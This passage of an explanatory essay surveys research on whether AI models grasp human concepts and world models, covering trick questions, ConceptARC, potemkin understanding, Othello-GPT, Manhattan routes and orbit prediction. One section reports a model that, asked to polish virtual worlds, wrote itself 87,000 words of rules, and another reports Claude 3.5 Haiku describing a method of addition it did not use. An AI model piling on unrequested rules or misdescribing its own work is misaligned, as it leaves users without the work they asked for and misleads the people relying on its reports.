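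Neither the small sample nor the use of an image generator to make the pictures can explain a gap of 85 points. If the generator had garbled the pictures, people would have failed too. Misreading images also matters in practice. A model that misreads a wiring diagram will give an electrician the wrong answer, however well it understands electricity.

A driving test in September 2026 gives some newer evidence about sight. Four models tried to steer a real Toyota Corolla very slowly along a course marked with cones in an empty car park, with a person at the wheel for safety. Only GPT-6 Astra finished, according to Hi-News.ru's *Впервые нейросети посадили за руль настоящего автомобиля. Доехала только одна* (2026). Claude Fable 5.1 was among the three that did not. GPT-6 Astra evidently sees well enough to avoid large orange cones at low speed, but that is much easier than following a rope through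 a tangle. Steering also depends on timing, so the other three may have failed for reasons other than sight.

### Comparing the explanations

Learned shortcuts explain the car wash failures best. In most text about short distances, walking is the sensible choice, so training strengthens the connection between "near" and "walk". If this connection causes the errors, a weaker cue should produce fewer of them. In a separate test of 14 models, Li and colleagues found that average accuracy rose from 70% with a strong misleading cue to 76% with a medium one and 84% with a weak one. Numbers may be especially distracting because reasoning models train on so many maths problems, in which the numbers are usually needed to find the answer.

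A related explanation is that models do worse when the right answer is uncommon text. In 2023 McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-4 messages in a simple cipher. It decoded 51% correctly when the hidden message was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one, even though the steps were the same. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the finding helps explain why models fail rare questions that closely resemble common ones. One example is whether to walk to a car wash, which people discuss much less often than whether to walk to a nearby shop.

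Rarity can't be the whole explanation, though. If it were, models should struggle with unusual questions of every kind, but Li and colleagues found the errors concentrated on questions where an object has to be present. The car wash question has also spread so widely online that a newer model may have learned the answer from discussions of it, so the question about tyres is a better test.

People take shortcuts too. Many people, asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, answer "two", though they know it was Noah. The car wash failure is very similar, because the question draws attention away from something the model knows. Designers also tend to overestimate how easy their questions are for people, who averaged only 84% on SimpleBench. Li and colleagues dropped their own version of the car wash question from the 100 pairs because it failed their checks with human raters both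 before and after a rewrite. The recorded reason does not specify which check it failed, so the raters may have known to drive but found the wording unnatural. But trick questions explain only part of the gap, since people did very well on the remaining pairs and on ActiveVision.

Differences between what people practise and what models are trained on help explain models' uneven capability. People mostly find things easy because they have practised them since childhood, such as looking at things and taking along what they need. Models become good at what their training covers well, and developers can generate and check millions of maths and programming problems. But people rarely write down that you should bring your car to the car wash, because nobody needs to be told.

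### Taste and judgement in newer models

The text-question studies and ActiveVision all tested models older than GPT-6, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2, so they can't show how large the gaps are now. Recent models score near human level on SimpleBench, which suggests that the gap on written trick questions has narrowed a lot.

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business professor Ethan Mollick (2026), who tried Fable 5.2 before its release in November, judged that it was "almost" an artificial general intelligence. He defined this as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do on a computer. In his view, the model still falls well behind people in places, but its unevenness is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations", which makes it harder to describe.

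Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to recreate, as something fun, a famously punishing literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The model first produced an accurate but joyless fifteen-week course website with tests. After he complained, it produced a childish game about ringing bells. It also confidently interpreted poems without considering what Auden had written about them. The model fixed each problem within minutes of being told about it, but did not identify any itself.

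In another trial, Fable 5.2 led a team of AI agents that built 328 virtual 3D worlds in two days, with very uneven results. Mollick told it to stop building more and polish the existing ones. In response, it set up a bureaucracy with 87,000 words of rules for itself, according to 凤凰网's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026).

Mollick's judgement rests on his own experience with tasks he chose himself, and he wonders whether he was partly to blame for not specifying what he wanted. His definition also leaves out work that involves the physical world, where poor sight would matter most. But Kelly Hong (2026) of Epoch AI also found that the newest models fall short at work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* tested six models on Epoch AI's own tasks, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

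Mollick's examples may also have more in common with the car wash question than his summary suggests. When he asked for a fun version of a course, the model gave him just a course, and when he asked for better worlds, it gave him a rulebook. Both times it acted on the most obvious part of the request and missed its purpose. One difference is that a developer can automatically mark "walk" as wrong and train against it, but a person has to look at a website to judge whether it is dull.

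## Do models reach right answers through human concepts?

Models usually reach right answers through the concepts that people would use, but they rely more often than people do on other, less dependable patterns. A score doesn't show which a model used. For example, an assistant that has seen three urgent emails, all of which arrived in the morning, might conclude that morning emails are urgent and still sort many new emails correctly. So researchers have asked models to state the rule behind each answer, and have checked whether a model that can define a concept can also use it.

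### Asking for the rule as well as the answer

ConceptARC is a set of coloured-grid puzzles like those of the first ARC-AGI test, but simpler. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after a rule is applied, and the solver must apply the same rule to a test grid. The designers built the puzzles around 16 basic concepts, such as "inside and outside", "above and below" and "same and different". There are 480 puzzles, counting each test grid separately.

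Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave the puzzles to three reasoning models: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Each model had to write down the rule in words as well as produce the final grid. The researchers then sorted these rules, and rules that people had written for the same puzzles, into three kinds:

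- An intended rule uses the concept that the designers had in mind.
- An unintended rule fits all the examples but relies on some other pattern.
- A wrong rule does not fit the examples.

This takes some judgement. When four annotators sorted the same 192 rules independently, any two of them agreed about 85% of the time.

In one puzzle, the second grid of each pair is a copy of the first without its top and bottom objects. People saw the grids as pictures. The models received them as tables of numbers, with 0 for black and 1 to 9 for the other colours. Here are four of the rules, in shortened form:

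| Solver | Rule | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Remove the top object and the bottom object | Intended |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Remove the topmost and bottommost coloured regions | Intended |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Sort the shapes by size, then by colour number, and remove the first two | Unintended |
| o3 | Remove every shape of the smallest size | Wrong |

Gemini's rule treats the colour numbers as if their order mattered, although they are arbitrary labels. The rule fits the examples only by coincidence, and Gemini got the test grid wrong.

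On answers alone, o3 did slightly better than people, with 77.1% right against 73.0%. But when the researchers looked only at right answers, they found that people had used the intended concept more often than any of the models:

| Rules behind right answers | Intended | Unintended | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91% | 4% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80% | 10% | 9% |
| o3 | 73% | 21% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 20% | 8% |

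The models' figures come from runs in which they could also write and run programs. Being able to do so left o3's accuracy about the same, at 75.6%. The human figures leave out the 19% of rules that were missing or too unclear to sort.

A bigger problem with the comparison is that people saw pictures, while the models were given tables of numbers. Objects stand out in a picture, but in a table the size of the numbers does, so people given the tables might have taken some of the same shortcuts. Nobody has tested this. Beger and colleagues reply that others have taken high scores on these same tables as proof of human-like abstraction, and that their results undermine that inference whatever people would do. The reply is fair, but the table above may still exaggerate how differently people and models think.

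### Accuracy can mislead in both directions

A model can find the right concept and still get the grid wrong, so the next table counts intended rules across all 480 puzzles, whether or not the final grid was right.

| | Right answers, text | Intended rules, text | Right answers, images | Intended rules, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76% | 57% | 29% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 46% | 6% | 24% |
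| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 57% | 7% | 14% |

With text input, o3 and Gemini gave the right answer much more often than they found the intended rule, so their accuracy overstates how well they grasped the concepts. Claude was an exception. It found the intended rule about as often as its grids were marked correct, partly because it lost marks for putting some correct grids in the wrong format.

On image puzzles, accuracy understates what all three models grasped. They often described the right rule but failed to apply it because they misjudged the size of the grid, put objects slightly out of place or mixed up colours. Beger and colleagues found such visual errors in about half of o3's responses to images and three quarters of Gemini's. Image-analysis programs helped o3 a great deal. Without them it solved only 5.6% of the image puzzles, largely because it misread the images, not because it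 misunderstood the rules, as with the tangled ropes of ActiveVision.

### Does a stated rule show how the model got its answer?

The argument so far assumes that the rule a model writes is related to how it solved the puzzle. Beger and colleagues found that the rule matched the model's grid in more than 90% of cases, including cases where the grid was wrong. But this shows only that the rule describes the answer. A model could find the answer in some other way and then write a rule that fits it, just as people often give sensible reasons for choices they made on other grounds.

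The odder rules are harder to explain away, because a model that had simply removed the top and bottom objects would be unlikely to describe a sorting procedure based on colour numbers. But when the researchers ran 48 of the puzzles three times, a model's rule was of the same kind in all three runs only about 55% of the time. So a stated rule is better evidence of the kinds of pattern a model tends to pick up than of a fixed method for a particular puzzle.

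Another experiment did not rely on the model's own account. The researchers replaced the digits 0 to 9 in the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with symbols such as "?" and "&", which left the shapes unchanged. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 77% and 81% in two runs with digits, but scored 63% and 67% with symbols, so its success depended partly on the digits. The experiment can't show whether the model was using their order, as Gemini did, or had just had more practice at reading grids made of digits.

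### A different understanding or a missing one?

One could argue that an unintended rule that works is just a different way of understanding the puzzle. A few examples always fit many rules, and the "intended" rule is only the one the designer had in mind.

Some of the rules support this reply. In an "inside and outside" puzzle, Gemini treated a coloured cell as outside if it touched a black area that stretched to the edge of the grid. Beger and colleagues counted this rule as unintended because it uses connections between neighbouring cells as a stand-in for containment. But a mathematician might define "outside" in much the same way, as the region from which you can reach the edge without crossing a wall.

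Other rules do miss part of the human concept. In one puzzle, the task was to find the shape at the bottom of an overlapping stack. Claude picked the shape that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it, which tends to work because the other shapes cover part of the bottom one. This rule would have given the right answer for every test grid, but it could wrongly pick a hollow ring at the top of a stack.

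Based on the published figures, o3 answered the test grid correctly about 96% of the time when it stated an intended rule and about 55% of the time when it stated an unintended one. The gap was similar for Gemini (95% and 54%) and Claude (77% and 36%). The rules may not explain the whole gap, because hard puzzles may have caused both the unintended rules and the errors.

This check is also somewhat circular, because the designer's concept determines which answer to the test grid counts as right. Still, fitting the examples is not enough to justify Gemini's sorting rule, since the same defence would cover the assistant that treats morning emails as urgent. Much of common sense consists of seeing which features of an example other people consider relevant. So the reply works for a rule like Gemini's test for "outside", which picks out nearly the same cases as the human concept, but not for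 rules that agree with the human concept only on the examples.

### Ten test grids for each puzzle

A partly correct rule can easily pass a single test grid, so in *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) created 1,600 new tasks, 100 for each of the 16 concepts, with three examples and ten test grids per task. A program assembles each task from a layout, a way of selecting objects and an action. For example, a task might be to recolour the objects inside a rectangle, and replacing "inside" with "above" produces a new task.

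The best model tested, Qwen3.5-27B from the Chinese company Alibaba, solved 63.5% of the test grids. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the tasks but all ten in only 23%. It did best on finding the centre of something (83%) and worst on counting (33%) and on telling whether things are the same or different (36%).

A solver that had exactly the right rule and applied it carefully would solve all ten grids. Flawed tasks don't seem to explain the low figure of 23%, because the researchers checked every task by hand, and at least one of their models solved all ten grids in 69% of the tasks. But one wrong cell makes a whole grid wrong, so some of the failures are probably slips by a model that had the right rule. People got only 73% of the original puzzles right, and without human scores on the new tasks, it is also hard to say how unusual such inconsistency is.

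Part of the difficulty is learning from so few examples. Mondorf and colleagues also trained a small network, with 18 million weights, only on these tasks. It got 17.6% of the test grids right with three examples per task and 77.4% with 24. With 24 examples, it solved all ten grids in 58% of the tasks, more than any of the language models did with three. This fits Griffiths's point that people need strong built-in expectations because they have to generalise from little evidence. A network without those expectations can learn similar rules, but it needs more examples to rule out the alternatives.

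The researchers then looked at how the models represented the tasks internally. They recorded a network's internal state just after it had processed the three examples, and asked whether two tasks that share a label have more similar states than two tasks that don't. Guessing would give 50%. At the layer of Qwen3.5-27B where the effect was clearest, the results were:

| Tasks share the same | How often their internal states are closer |
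|---|---|
| Action, such as recolouring or moving objects | 73% |
| ConceptARC concept, such as "inside and outside" | 65% |
| Layout | 63% |
| Way of selecting objects | 58% |

Grouping by action remained almost as strong when the researchers compared only tasks that looked alike, so visual similarity doesn't explain the grouping. The models had evidently found something that very different puzzles have in common.

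The models' concepts of recolouring, moving and removing don't match the benchmark's list, but they are human concepts too, and people who had to sort the puzzles into piles might well choose the same ones. Mondorf and colleagues point out that the finding is only a correlation. They did not alter the models' internal states to see whether the answers changed, so the models may not use this structure when they solve a task.

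The researchers chose only language models with openly available weights so that others could repeat the work. The results therefore can't show how the leading proprietary models would do, and those models now complete ARC-AGI-3's much harder games almost perfectly.

### Defining a concept and then misapplying it

Another way to test for human concepts is to see whether a model's abilities go together as a person's do. Someone who can explain what a haiku is can normally also recognise and write one. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that exams for people depend on this. People misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. If you think a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, all your haikus will be wrong in the same way, and a well-chosen question or two will expose the mistake.

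They define an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that labels every relevant piece of text as valid or invalid, and call the correct interpretation *f*\*. A keystone is a smallest set of questions such that any human interpretation that agrees with *f*\* on all of them agrees with it everywhere. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers every question in the keystone correctly but its interpretation differs from *f*\* somewhere else. The name comes from the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great. Passing an exam designed for people is therefore good evidence of understanding only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do.

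GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then completed a poem in that scheme with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly said no.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, using a correct definition as the keystone. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. The researchers then measured the potemkin rate, which is the share of questions about using a concept that a model gets wrong, counting only concepts it has defined correctly:

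| Task | Potemkin rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether something is an example of the concept | 55% | 28% |
| Produce an example that meets certain conditions | 40% | 40% |
| Edit something so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 40% | 40% |

The two columns differ in the first row because a model could get half of those yes-or-no questions right by guessing. The researchers doubled the error rate there so that 100% would mean the model did no better than chance.

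In another test, models produced examples and later judged whether those examples were correct. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time, while the reasoning model o3-mini did so less than 2% of the time. But reasoning did not clearly help models use concepts. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was slightly better than DeepSeek-V3 at recognising examples but worse at editing them.

The LessWrong forum post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that many students memorise definitions they can't apply, so a correct definition is weak evidence of understanding even in people. This seems right, and it weakens the claim that no human would define a concept correctly and then fail to apply it. Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipated the objection. They also required several correct uses of a concept before counting it as understood, and this made later errors only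 a little less common.

Another criticism in the post is that the study had no human baseline. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make, but examples can't establish how often people err. The lack of a baseline matters most for the psychology questions, some of which asked whether the writer of a Reddit post showed a bias such as "naive cynicism". Experts labelled these Reddit posts by majority vote, and a person who knew the definition could easily disagree with them. The post overcorrects the study's figures, though, by halving all three rates when the researchers had doubled only the first.

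Later work has found that models sometimes fail to apply knowledge in other subjects too. *KLEAR* (2026), a set of questions in Korean, holds the required knowledge constant while making it harder to apply. Even when the researchers supplied the knowledge, eight models scored only 63% to 94% on the hardest questions. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) used a game about where competing sellers should locate. The small model GPT-4.1-mini described a correct strategy about 30% of the time but carried one out only once in 135 attempts. The newer GPT-5-mini did so more often.

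Models can also misjudge definitions. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports that models detect when a term appears in the wrong context but, when the context is right, accept some false definitions and reject some correct ones. Giving a correct definition may therefore be weak evidence that a model would recognise a subtly wrong one.

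### Five uses of one rule

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) combined the two lines of research in *PotARCin*. For each of the 400 public training puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, they asked newer models to use the puzzle's rule in five ways: write it as a program, judge whether new pairs of grids follow it, make up a new pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from a pair's second grid to a possible first grid.

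| | Ordinary puzzle | All five uses |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88% | 38% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 47% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 73% | 21% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63% | 39% |

On 50 new puzzles that the researchers made by hand, no model managed all five uses more than 8% of the time.

Much of each drop comes from requiring success at all five uses. A solver with an independent 90% chance of success at each use would manage all five only 59% of the time. The researchers also ran most of the models at low reasoning effort and did not give the five tasks to a sample of ordinary people, who would surely make some mistakes too.

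When GPT-5.4 had written a correct program for the rule, it misjudged only about 3% of the pairs it had to check, but about 18% of the new pairs it made up broke the rule. So the pattern that Mancoridis and colleagues described persisted in 2026, at least when a model had to produce examples.

It is less clear whether this means the model had conflicting versions of the rule. The researchers took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had succeeded at all five uses and tested it again. Trying the five uses once each exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, while trying a single use five times exposed one in 20.2%. Without the least consistent use, making up new pairs, the figures were 15.0% and 14.4%. Most of the failures would therefore have appeared if the researchers had just asked the same kind of question again. That looks more like unreliable application of a known rule than an ability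 only to recite it.

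## Do models contain a model of the world?

Some networks build an accurate internal model of a small world, such as a board game or a city's streets, although nobody gave them one. Others predict very well without the model a scientist would use. The clearest evidence comes from small networks that do a single task, because researchers know what the right model looks like and can search for it. Searching inside a network also avoids a problem with ConceptARC, where the rule a model wrote down might not be the one it used.

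### How a probe works

A linear probe tries to read a fact from the list of numbers that a network uses to represent a token. Suppose the fact is whether a square on a board is empty, black or white. The probe calculates

*p*(*x*) = softmax(*Wx*),

where *x* is the list and *W* is a table of weights with one row for each possible answer. To get the score for "empty", the probe multiplies each number in the list by the matching weight in the "empty" row and adds up the results. It does the same for "black" and "white", and the softmax function turns the three scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Researchers leave the network alone and adjust only *W*, using many positions for which they know the answer. They then try the probe on new games. If it does well, the list contains the information in a fairly simple form. A nonlinear probe replaces the table with a small network, which can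 extract information in more tangled forms, but then the probe may be doing some of the work itself.

A successful probe does not show that the network uses the information. You can read a tree's age from its rings, but the tree doesn't use that information. Probes can even partly succeed on a network with random weights. On an untrained copy of Othello-GPT, a network built to predict moves in the board game Othello, they got nearly three quarters of the squares right, because random weights still preserve some information about the moves.

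So researchers also change the network's internal numbers until the probe reads a different board, let the network continue, and check whether its output fits the new board. If the network didn't use the information the probe found, its output would not change in this way.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known test of this kind, which uses the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the whole board, and a disc can change colour many times.

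Othello-GPT was trained on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as A4 or H6, and the network never received the rules or a picture of the board. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. To rule out memorization, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. That copy's top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time.

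A linear probe got just under 80% of the squares right, but a nonlinear one got about 98%. Li and colleagues then changed single squares in the network's internal state and compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both missing and extra moves as mistakes. The network averaged 0.12 mistakes per position, compared with 2.68 when they left its internal state alone. The intervention worked equally well on boards that no legal game can reach, for which Othello-GPT can't have remembered the right moves from any game. On those boards it averaged 0.06 mistakes, compared with 2.59 without the intervention.

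Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the earlier linear probe failed because it looked for black and white discs, while the network represents which discs belong to the player about to move. When they trained a linear probe to label each square "mine", "yours" or "empty", it got 99.6% of the squares right. They could also flip a disc in the internal board by adding a fixed list of numbers to the network's activations. So a failed probe may only mean that researchers looked for the wrong concept.

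Othello-GPT's internal board only partly explains how it plays. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it completes the board. By then most squares are full and many of the empty ones are legal moves, so a simpler shortcut may be enough. Yet changing the internal board still changed the network's predictions late in the game, which suggests that it uses both the board and the shortcuts.

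Yuan and Søgaard (2025) later trained seven language models on Othello in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, and all seven learned similar features of the board. This somewhat supports Wentworth's claim that different systems will settle on the same summaries. But all seven are transformers, the network design behind nearly all current language models, and they learned from the same kind of data.

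### A network that learned Manhattan

A network can predict legal moves without any model of its world if most moves are legal. For example, Connect 4 could be played with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A program that ignored the board and picked columns at random would make a legal move more than 99% of the time, because the columns would rarely be full.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues wanted a stricter test. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), they trained networks on routes through Manhattan, each written as a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "south-west". One network learned from the shortest routes between places where taxi passengers had got in and out. Another learned from the shortest routes when street lengths varied, as they might with traffic, and a third learned from random wandering.

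Their test used two different routes to the same intersection, on trips with the same destination. The same turns are legal after either route, so a network that correctly tracks its location should accept the same continuations after both. In the last column, 1 is a perfect score.

| The network learned from | Next turn legal | Linear probe finds the intersection | Same continuations after both routes |
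|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | Nearly 100% | 91% | 0.10 |
| Shortest routes with varied traffic | Nearly 100% | 92% | 0.05 |
| Random wandering | Nearly 100% | 99% | 0.50 |

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the networks' routes. Even the map from the random-wandering network contained streets that pointed in impossible directions or would have had to pass over other streets. Flaws like these had practical effects when the researchers simulated detours by replacing some of a network's turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest. The shortest-route network normally produced a valid route 99% of the time, but this fell to 66% when they replaced 1% of its turns and to 6% when they replaced 10%.

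On the same test, a network trained on random Othello games did well, but one trained on championship games did badly. Random games and random routes include many situations that expert players and taxi drivers avoid, so a network trained on them is more likely to learn the rules that cover every case.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, later looked inside the random-wandering network and found a far better map than its routes had suggested. They could identify the current intersection from the network's internal numbers with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They then "teleported" the taxi by replacing the internal pattern for its current intersection with the pattern for one next to the destination. In a sample of 200 cases, the network chose the turn that would reach the destination from the new place 93% of the time. It never chose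 that turn without the swap, and chose it only 8% of the time when they swapped in the pattern for a random intersection. They also found a kind of compass that recorded the direction of the destination. When they disabled it, the network still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations.

The network produced impossible streets because it has to represent more than 4,500 intersections in a fairly small space, so their patterns overlap. On a long ride that is still far from its destination, the pattern for the true position gets weaker, and the pattern for some other intersection can become stronger. The network then makes a turn that would be legal at that other intersection. Such situations made up 0.1% of its training data but 5.4% of the test that produced the strange map. When the researchers kept strengthening the correct position during a ride, the share of rides without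 an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

Vafa and colleagues had anticipated the objection that the network had the right map and only made errors in using it. They added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, and the map reconstructed from those routes looked much more like Manhattan than the one reconstructed from the network's routes. But errors that come from mistaking one place for another are not random, so this test does not rule out that explanation. The reanalysis makes a strong case that the network trained on random walks has a map and uses it.

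It does not apply to the other two networks, which had learned from shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% and 17% of intersections in them, and detours disrupted these two most easily. Developers need to know whether a network has a bad map or gets lost using a good one, because the remedies differ, though a passenger may not care.

### Giving a network a new task

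A network might use an internal model for its original task and be unable to use it for anything else. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, therefore tested how networks learn new tasks. When a learner has only a few examples, it has to fill in the rest somehow, and its inductive bias is its tendency to fill in the gaps in one way and not another. If you know Othello and see that two different sequences of moves lead to the same board, you will expect anything that is true of the board after one to be true after the other. The inductive bias probe checks whether a network behaves as if it had this expectation:

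1. Choose the model you are testing for. In Othello, it is a function φ that gives the board φ(*x*) after a sequence of moves *x*.
2. Give each board a random label, 0 or 1, and make a small set of examples in which every sequence has the label of the board it leads to.
3. Train a copy of the network on these examples.
4. Have the copy predict the labels of other sequences. Call its prediction *m*(*x*).
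5. Repeat the process many times, with new random labels and a fresh copy of the network.
6. Compare the predictions for pairs of sequences, *x* and *x*′.

Two scores summarise the comparison:

*R* = *P*(*m*(*x*) = *m*(*x*′) | φ(*x*) = φ(*x*′))

*D* = 1 − *P*(*m*(*x*) = *m*(*x*′) | φ(*x*) ≠ φ(*x*′))

*R* is high if the network treats two routes to the same board alike, and *D* is high if it treats different boards differently. A network that always outputs "0" gets a perfect *R* but the worst possible *D*, so a good result requires both to be high. The published scores rescale *R* and *D* so that 0 means no better than an uninformative model and 1 is perfect.

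A transformer trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 for *R* and 0.62 for *D*. An untrained transformer did no worse, with 0.71 and 0.84. The trained networks tended to treat two boards alike if the boards allowed the same next moves. When the researchers trained one to output the board, it often got some discs wrong without changing which moves were legal. The taxi network likewise had similar patterns for intersections with the same legal turns.

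These scores probably understate what the transformer had learned. On a fuller version of a new task, judging whether a board had more black or white discs, it was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for an untrained transformer. So learning the game had taught it something useful about boards.

### Accurate orbits and a nonsensical law

The astronomer Johannes Kepler described the orbits of planets as ellipses, which was enough to predict where the planets would go. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation that also applies to much else. The most striking result in the 2025 study comes from Vafa and colleagues' test of whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law.

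They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planets' positions. It predicted new orbits almost perfectly, with an *R*² above 0.9999. (*R*² is the share of the variation in a quantity that a prediction accounts for, so 1 is perfect.) They then gave it some examples of the force between a planet and its sun and trained it to predict the rest. Newton's law is

*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

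where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The network's predictions were poor. The researchers used a program to search for a short formula that fitted them, and got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One of them was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), in which the distance has no effect at all.

A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities did lead to Newton's law in all five samples, so the examples contained enough information. The comparison slightly favors the simple method, because the network received only positions. A planet's mass can also hardly be inferred from its path when the sun is far heavier. The researchers partly allowed for this by giving the network two true forces from each test system. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect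 the motion, and again got a nonsensical law.

In a small additional test, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro received the positions of a planet at 450 times and the force at ten of them, and had to predict the remaining forces. The prompt called the forces only "outcomes". Most of the predictions were poor, although models of this kind can easily state Newton's law. As with the car wash question, having the relevant knowledge was not enough for the models to use it. But the test covered only five solar systems, and all three models are now old.

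### From Kepler to Newton

In *From Kepler to Newton* (February 2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues at Stanford University traced the failure to particular design choices and made three changes.

The first concerned how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token. At the start of training, such a network has no information that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. When Liu and colleagues examined the original network, they found that it had learned only a rough map of space, in which a circular orbit became four fuzzy clouds. Without accurate distances, a network can't calculate a force that depends on distance, so Liu and colleagues used continuous numbers for the positions instead.

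Continuous numbers had worked worse than bins in the original study because small errors build up when a network predicts each position from its own earlier predictions. The second change added random noise to the positions during training, so the network learned to cope with imperfect ones. With a suitable amount of noise, continuous numbers gave better predictions than bins.

These two changes produced a network more like Kepler than Newton. The third was to limit how many past positions it could use. Newton's laws need only two, because over a short time step Δ*t*,

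next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δ*t*)².

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at a steady speed, and the last adds the pull of the sun. Linear probes then found different things inside networks with short and long memories:

| Past positions available | *R*² for the shape of the ellipse | *R*² for the force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 0.998 | About 0.9 |
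| 2 | About 0.9 | About 0.999 |

So the original failure does not show that transformers cannot represent forces. But the network with the longer memory, which represented forces less precisely, made better predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Developers who choose networks by how well they predict may therefore end up with one that fits ellipses to orbits, as Kepler did. This is a human way to think about planets, but it is less useful than representing forces for a new problem such as steering a spacecraft.

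It remains open whether the Newtonian network would pass the test that the original one failed. Liu and colleagues used linear probes to read forces from the network. They did not train it to predict forces and look for the law its predictions implied, or change its internal forces to see whether its predictions changed accordingly. In their simulations the sun always has the same mass, so the force depends only on the planet's position, which the network receives directly. The fact that probes can read the force is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds. They also gave the network a memory of two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's laws, and a scientist looking for an unknown law would not know what to choose.

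### Systems with a built-in predictor

Some systems contain a component built solely to predict the effects of the system's actions. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) tested three of these systems on simple tasks such as swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart. They gave the predictor a starting point and a series of actions, let it run without further observations, and compared its predictions with what the system inferred from the real outcome.

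Systems that learned from images often did the task well even though their predictions quickly became inaccurate. The researchers tested one of them, TD-MPC2, by planning with its predictor alone, without the other parts that help it choose actions. Its scores on the pendulum and cart tasks dropped sharply, so those parts had been compensating for a bad predictor.

They also showed how a probe can miss such a failure. In a simulation, they made every internal state perfectly readable but added noise to the predictions of what would happen next. Performance got worse, but the probe still scored perfectly, because reading where the cart is now doesn't test the prediction of where it will be in a second.

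### Features and neurons in large language models

Researchers can't write down the right model for everything that people discuss, so they search large language models for features, which are internal patterns that stand for something recognisable. In 2024 Anthropic's researchers found millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, as Beckmann and Queloz (2025) describe in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in photographs, and reached its strongest level only when the bridge was present. A more abstract feature responded to transport links, including ferries, tunnels and wormholes.

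The researchers also fixed the bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model then claimed to be the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that the feature affects what the model writes. The experiment is weaker evidence about what the feature does in ordinary use, because the feature never gets that strong by itself.

A model can have human concepts and still use methods that few people would. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the sum roughly, while another worked out the last digit exactly, from the fact that 6 plus 9 ends in 5. Combining the two gave 95. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. A person who gives that explanation has usually just used the method, but the model had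 presumably learned the explanation from people's writing, separately from learning to add.

Researchers have also found that some individual neurons, the units inside each layer that output a single number, respond to specific concepts, as Keller and Eisenmann report. Such findings help researchers work out what a network is doing, but they are weaker evidence that its concepts are human-like. Some features and neurons may match no human concept, and others may match one only in the cases researchers checked. KataGo's concept of a safe group of stones, for example, would have looked normal to anyone who never tested it on a ring. And even if every part of the addition method is easy to understand, the whole method differs from the one taught in schools.

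### Three tiers of understanding

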